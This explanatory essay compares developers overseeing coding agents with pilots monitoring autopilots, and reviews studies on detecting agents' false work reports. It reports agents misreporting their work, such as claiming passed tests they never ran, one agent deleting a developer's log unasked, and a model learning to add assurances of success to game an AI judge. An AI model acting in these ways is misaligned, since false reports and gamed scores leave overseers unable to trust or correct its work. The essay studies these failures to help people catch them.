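If a developer asks a coding agent whether a file is up to date, the answer is another work report, which can repeat the mistake in the first one. When the developer instead asks the agent to run a test or print the file, the surrounding software records a new result. That result gives the developer independent evidence only if they read it themselves and don't rely on the agent's summary.

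The wording of a developer's question can also influence the agent's answer. One participant in Kumar and colleagues' study lost confidence in the agent because it would reverse any change they called wrong. Another participant deliberately asked open questions, such as whether a change might have bad consequences, and found more problems in the code.

Some developers check one agent's answer against another's. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

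A pilot's colleague can check the instruments again before answering, and procedures often require it, while a coding agent may answer from the existing conversation without making a new tool call. People can still give false answers, as the second officer of the Royal Majesty did about the buoy.

### The two jobs compared

The main differences, and their probable effects, are as follows:

| | Flight crew | Developer | Probable effect on the developer's discovery |
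|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Two pilots with set roles, and a controller on radar | Usually one person, sometimes with a later reviewer | Later |
| When they look | Throughout the flight | Mostly before and after the agent's work | Later |
| What they look at | Flight instruments and mode displays | Plans, reports, code and test results | Later if they rely on the report, earlier if they run the program |
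| How soon an error shows | Seconds to hours | Seconds to months | Later for code that people rarely run |
| Whether they can undo it | The aircraft can't stop or go back | Usually, but not always | Earlier, once they suspect a problem |
| Training | Licence and training on the aircraft type | None required for using an agent | Later |

The last column is inference, because these studies did not test how any of the differences affects how long discovery takes. They mostly measured when developers look and what they look at, and even those measurements aren't directly comparable with the cockpit data, because the pilots in the simulator studies were checking a label during the flight, while the developers were reading finished work with no time limit.

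### What should delay discovery

A second person may see a developer's work only after the agent has finished, and may not test the agent's claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by six agents to make software run faster. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, accepted 57 per cent of the attempts they had decided on. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent as an agent built up a record of accepted work in the same project.

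An agent's good record is some evidence of good work, but it doesn't show that a particular change made the program faster. The researchers reran 23 of the rejected changes and could confirm the claimed improvement in only six. This was a small pilot that used mostly agent-written tests, and it provides no direct evidence about the accepted changes. Still, a maintainer who relies on an agent's reputation isn't checking its claim independently, whereas a controller does independently check an aircraft's course.

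Errors in software can also stay hidden for longer. An aircraft has to level off, turn and land at particular times, so a wrong setting that affects the flight usually becomes apparent before the flight ends. Code has no such deadline, so if an agent falsely reports that a program can recover from a failed disk, nobody may find out until a disk fails.

Developers may also lack the knowledge to suspect a problem. Pilots train on a particular type of aircraft, even if their courses leave gaps. Developers need no qualification to use an agent, and they may learn little about it when it changes. One interviewee used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know which model it ran on. The SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied involved 15 model versions.

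Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps people recover from problems. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a language model rated each person's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of experts' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4 per cent of novices'. Part of this difference may result from the expertise rating itself, which took account of what people asked the agent to verify.

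### What should speed it up

Once a developer suspects a false claim, it is often easier to investigate than a problem in flight. The developer can pause to think, run the program again with the same data, change one thing at a time, or compare it with yesterday's version. A crew that suspects the aircraft is in the wrong mode has to keep flying while investigating, and can't repeat the last minute with a different setting.

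Dividing the work into small steps gives developers more chances to check it. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time resolved 83 per cent of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once resolved 38 per cent. The developers chose their own approach and most of their own issues, so the approach may not explain the whole difference.

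Most of what coding agents do is probably reversible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched logs of agents' actions for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting a project's shared history. They found 1,148, or 0.3 per cent of all actions. At most, about a fifth of the sessions with any actions contained such a command. The search could overstate the danger, because deleting a temporary folder is harmless, or understate it, because an ordinary command can send an email or change a live database.

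Developers don't always use the controls they have. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants stopped the agent early in 11 per cent of prompts and returned to a saved checkpoint in 15 per cent of issues. One participant thought the agent had stopped doing anything useful but let it finish for fear of breaking something. In another session, the agent ran tests that nobody had asked for and deleted the log the developer was reading. The editor could undo code changes, but not everything a command did.

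Taking over from the automation can also be harder for a developer than for a pilot. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft by hand, a skill that pilots practise. A developer who takes over from an agent may first have to understand a lot of unfamiliar code. One interviewee spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

Being able to undo mistakes may delay their discovery, because a developer who expects to fix any problem easily later has less reason to look for it now. Delaying the check can be sensible for a prototype, but it becomes risky once other work depends on the false claim, because restoring the old version then means undoing that work too.

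## What helps people notice sooner?

Better displays of an agent's work let people check it faster and feel more confident in the result, but in two small trials they helped people find few or no extra errors. Developers caught more faults after seeing which ones they had missed, though practice may explain the improvement. An automatic checker can find most misreports before anyone reads the report, but its tests measured its accuracy, not its effect on developers.

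| Cockpit remedy | Coding counterpart | Evidence for the coding remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calling out mode changes | Warning developers to check | Warned participants still missed most hidden faults |
| Displays of changes and the path ahead | Displays of the agent's work and its evidence | Faster checking and more confidence, little or no gain in errors found |
| Alerts | Automatic checking of claims | Accurate on labelled claims, no test with developers |
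| Practice in unusual situations | Feedback on missed faults | More faults found, but no comparison group |
| Simpler modes | Training agents to report accurately | A proposal |

### Telling people to look

The easiest remedy is to tell people what to watch. Woods and Sarter thought that telling pilots to watch the flight mode annunciator closely, or to call out its changes, generally fails to redirect their attention when the situation is changing. They presented this as a conclusion from their research but cited no trial of callouts. The eye-tracking studies support part of it. A callout would make pilots look at the label, but most pilots who looked at a wrong label still didn't notice that it was wrong.

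Developers are also told that passing tests doesn't guarantee correct code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave this warning to 36 people who knew some Python, telling them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. They then recorded what each participant did while using a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a fault that made the checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the fault was silent: the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement.

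Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The experimenters planted faults in code rather than false statements in reports, but a passing check can give the same false assurance as a report that the work is done.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each task:

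| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent's code had a silent fault | 71 |
| Participant did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest drop was between the second and third stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to check for.

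Telling people to check carefully doesn't tell them which cases to test. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent faults whether they met them before or after a failed check, so a visible failure did not work as a stronger warning overall. The timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after the failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that a failure renews people's attention for a short time. But if that attention had only faded, the fix rate should have returned to about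 40 per cent instead of falling to 9. The 11 tasks came from six people, so chance may explain much of the drop.

### Showing what changed and what comes next

Woods and Sarter wanted displays that highlight events and transitions, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. They expected little from minor adjustments to the annunciator. They called for a counterpart to the navigation map for climbs and descents, a vertical profile display that shows the planned path from the side. They warned that it would be harder to design than the map because it has to deal with time as well as three dimensions of space.

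A display that drew the predicted climb might have helped the captain who accidentally cancelled his altitude capture. As soon as he turned the wheel, it would have shown the aircraft climbing straight through 5,000 feet, about 14 seconds before the aircraft got there. This is a reason to build such a display, but in 1998 Woods and Sarter had no trial of one to report. They asked manufacturers, airlines, regulators and researchers to develop and test prototypes.

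The closest coding counterpart is the program map in *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026). It divides a project into up to about eight parts by what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. A part blinks while the agent is working on its files and stays highlighted after a change until the developer's next request. The map meets the first of Woods and Sarter's criteria and probably the third. It does less for the second because it shows where the agent is and has been, but not what the program should do next.

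In a trial with sixteen developers, eight used the map and eight used only the chat window for three tasks that built on one another. Afterwards the two groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. The map group seemed to know more about how the parts of the program were related and less about where particular code was, but with so few people both differences could be due to chance. Every participant's code passed the tests in every task, so the trial could not show whether the map led to better code.

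The map marked the parts of the program affected by a change 19 times, but participants looked into one of those parts before their next request only nine times. All eight participants admitted accepting some changes without really checking them, and Chou and colleagues think the visible passing tests made that easier. They did not measure whether the map helps people detect a false report. It would probably help most when an agent has changed the wrong part of a program, and least when the agent has changed the right part but misjudged the effect.

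### Faster checks and more confidence

Two trials measured whether people catch an agent's errors, although the agents operated web browsers and did not write code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with the usual display for such an agent, a long list of steps with screenshots. In a first study, 12 people used the agent for tasks such as working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save a family money. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it often estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed.

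The researchers then tried three shorter summaries on finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65 per cent. The summaries covered different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides that process.

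The final design combined the checklist with the full list of steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it brought up the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this design and half with the ordinary display. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the new design and 35 out of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary display.

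The published averages imply that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting answers that were right. Participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one, and they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. With the new display, they took about 230 seconds when they caught an error, down from 271. When they missed one, their confidence in the wrong answer was 4.82 out of 7, up from 3.64.

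*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters applied and the important passages highlighted. Someone who notices that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city can correct the search directly in the reopened page. This could save a lot of reading, since only a quarter of the agent's steps in 96 recorded runs mattered for checking its answer.

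Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with this system and four with the agent's full log and links to its sources. On the tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average with the system and 168 without it. The results for errors and confidence resemble those of the other trial:

| Trial | Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
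| | Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answers corrected | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| | Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Both trials were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants could also search the web, which may have reduced the differences between the displays' results, and people checking an agent at work often wouldn't bother to search. Saving time still helps if it makes people willing to check at all. But confidence rose much more clearly than the number of errors found, and a confident developer has less reason to check again.

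The checklist's ticks probably contributed, because the researchers prepared them by hand to match the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Someone who relied on the ticks was checking the agent's account against itself, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their GPS.

### Reports that carry their evidence

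A work report could do some of this without a separate display. Yang and colleagues propose that a report give, for each claim of success, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check and the supporting record, and that it also list what remains unchecked. The agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in program would then have reported that the plugin started there, but that its start-up in the real program was still unchecked. From such a report, the developer learns both what worked and what to try next. The report comes close to meeting Woods and Sarter's second criterion, because it points to a problem before the program misbehaves.

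Placing the evidence beside the claim would also have helped when the agent reported "All clean." The agent had kept only one line of the code checker's output, and a developer who saw that line might have asked whether the checker had found any errors.

Yang and colleagues extend the idea to notes that one agent session leaves for the next. These notes would list established results and their evidence separately from checks still to do. Otherwise, a later agent may mistake an unverified claim for an established result and build on it.

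In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present a system that groups an agent's raw log into larger steps and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. Their examples from data analysis and coding show that software can make these links, but don't show that reviewers find more errors with them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a simpler aid, marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log could have verified. This would catch the agent that reported passing tests after only searching the test files, but not the one that called a new version "deployed and healthy", because a health check did run, on the old version. A link is useful only if someone also checks whether the evidence concerns the right thing. Otherwise, a report full of links could raise confidence in the same way as the green ticks.

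### Checking claims automatically

A program can apply that question to every claim. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the records of the work that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence and reasons. Its input excludes everything after the report, so it can't rely on a complaint from the developer.

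In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", which means that more items load as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded more only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the difference. The same model missed it when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, without the special instructions.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled. For FaithDetector, precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90.93 per cent. Recall, the share of misreports it found, was 86.98 per cent. It also left 97.76 per cent of the accurate claims alone. These percentages are enough to recover the approximate counts. If M is the number of misreports, both sides of this equation give the number of false alarms:

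0.8698M × (1/0.9093 − 1) = 0.0224 × (2,356 − M)

The solution is M ≈ 484, which gives the following results:

| | Misreports found | Misreports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Same model, simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

The claims came from 409 reports, so a developer using FaithDetector would see a false alarm in about one report in ten. False alarms might be somewhat more common in practice, because the test left out claims that the researchers could not settle. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's results.

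Some false alarms are defensible but useless. One agent reported that a standard installation command had created a particular file. The command had run successfully and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had checked that the file existed.

Woods and Sarter's list of known mistakes in cockpit design includes nuisance alerts, excessive false alarms, and signals that distract a crew from something more serious. They imagine the response to one such warning as "silence that thing!" A sound that played whenever the automation adjusted the aircraft's trim would be accurate but would give pilots too much information. They also warn against adding an alarm for each new problem, because each one draws attention away from the others.

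Whether FaithDetector becomes a nuisance depends partly on how often agents misreport. If b is the share of claims that are misreports, and the detector's error rates stay the same, then

share of alarms that are correct = 0.8698b / (0.8698b + 0.0224(1 − b))

In the test, about 21 per cent of claims were false (b), so ten out of 11 alarms were correct. If agents improved until only 2 per cent of their claims were false, only 44 per cent of alarms would be correct. Developers would see fewer alarms but have more reason to ignore each one, including those about the most damaging misreports.

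Developers already deal with mistaken warnings from agents that review code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorts developers' responses to these agents' comments. Developers accepted the agent's comment in 114 discussions, and the comment was factually wrong or a false positive in 63. In one of those 63, the agent complained about the grammar of a correct message. These counts show that people have to spend time refuting mistaken comments, but they are not a false-alarm rate for FaithDetector, which does a different job.

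One way to make alarms less of a nuisance is to reserve them for claims that matter. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims they rely on when deciding what to accept, merge, deploy or build on. Alarms could also go to the agent first, so that it can correct the report or finish the work before the developer sees either. Yang and colleagues propose testing this approach, and expect it to cause interruptions, false alarms and delay.

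FaithDetector's accuracy is impressive, and much higher than that of the checker that failed Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's validation, but it doesn't show how much the tool helps developers. A direct test would give two groups of developers the same reports, some containing misreports, and show the alarms to only one group. It would compare how many misreports each group caught, how many accurate claims each rejected and how long each took. It should also count separately the misreports FaithDetector misses, because developers who come to treat a report without alarms as verified may catch fewer of those than they would have without the tool.

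### Practice and feedback

Woods and Sarter thought that more automation called for more training, because managing it requires new knowledge, but airlines were under pressure to train less. Instructors with little time taught recipes (fixed sequences of steps for common situations), although they knew these would not cover unusual ones. One comment from training managers was that the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off". Woods and Sarter recommended realistic practice in a wide range of situations throughout a pilot's career.

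The short training session for Boeing 737 first officers modestly improved their monitoring, which is some evidence that practice helps. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is a rough coding equivalent. After the first three tasks, they showed participants which of their solutions had really worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it.

In both rounds, participants checked beyond the compulsory minimum in about 92 per cent of attempts. But the share of attempts that produced evidence of the fault rose from 42 to 57 per cent, and the share in which the participant recognised it rose from 31 to 54 per cent. People apparently became better at choosing what to test and especially at understanding the result.

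The feedback may not have caused the gain. Every participant received it, so the gain could equally come from practice with this kind of task. It could also come from suspicion, since one participant said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap", and developers at work have no experimenter setting traps for them. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so participants found more faults without becoming much better at judging when they had missed one.

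Programming knowledge seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Developers may learn little about silent faults from ordinary use, because they often never find out that they missed one. A team could give them that feedback by rechecking a sample of accepted reports and telling them what they overlooked.

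### Rewarding accurate reports

Changing the machine can reduce how much people need to notice. Woods and Sarter gave high priority to simplifying how autopilot modes interact, especially indirect mode changes, and to making those interactions fit what pilots expect. They also saw that this is difficult because airlines use different modes. A mode that one airline could do without may be essential to another, so manufacturers accumulate features to satisfy them all.

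For coding agents, the equivalent is to train them to write fewer false reports. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. Falsely claiming to have finished a task would then lower an agent's score for the report without raising its score for the work, whereas the same claim can raise a single score for apparent success.

One suggested test of a scoring system keeps the work the same and varies the report. One version overstates the result, one is accurate, and one is so cautious that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate version should get the best score for reporting.

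If training only punished false claims, a coding agent could avoid the penalty by saying nothing about its work. For example, one agent claimed to have added a pop-up explanation in seven places in a program, but in one of them, a button on a chart, it had only imported the necessary code. A good correction would still list the places the agent had updated and say that the button was unfinished. If the agent mentioned none of them, the developer would have to search the code to find out what was done.

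A detector could score far more reports than people can, but an agent might then learn to score well with the detector instead of reporting accurately. Yang and colleagues cite a precedent in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The judge in another test they cite was harder to fool, and stock persuasive answers that ignored the question won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

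Training against FaithDetector could also favour the kinds of misreport it misses. The number of alarms would then fall whether or not reports had become more accurate, so fewer alarms would not show that the training had worked. Someone would have to check a random sample of reports by hand, as Yang and colleagues did to estimate how common misreports are, and keep those results out of the training. Yang and colleagues propose such training but report no experiment with it, and they leave open whether the detector's feedback would make reports more accurate without slowing the work.
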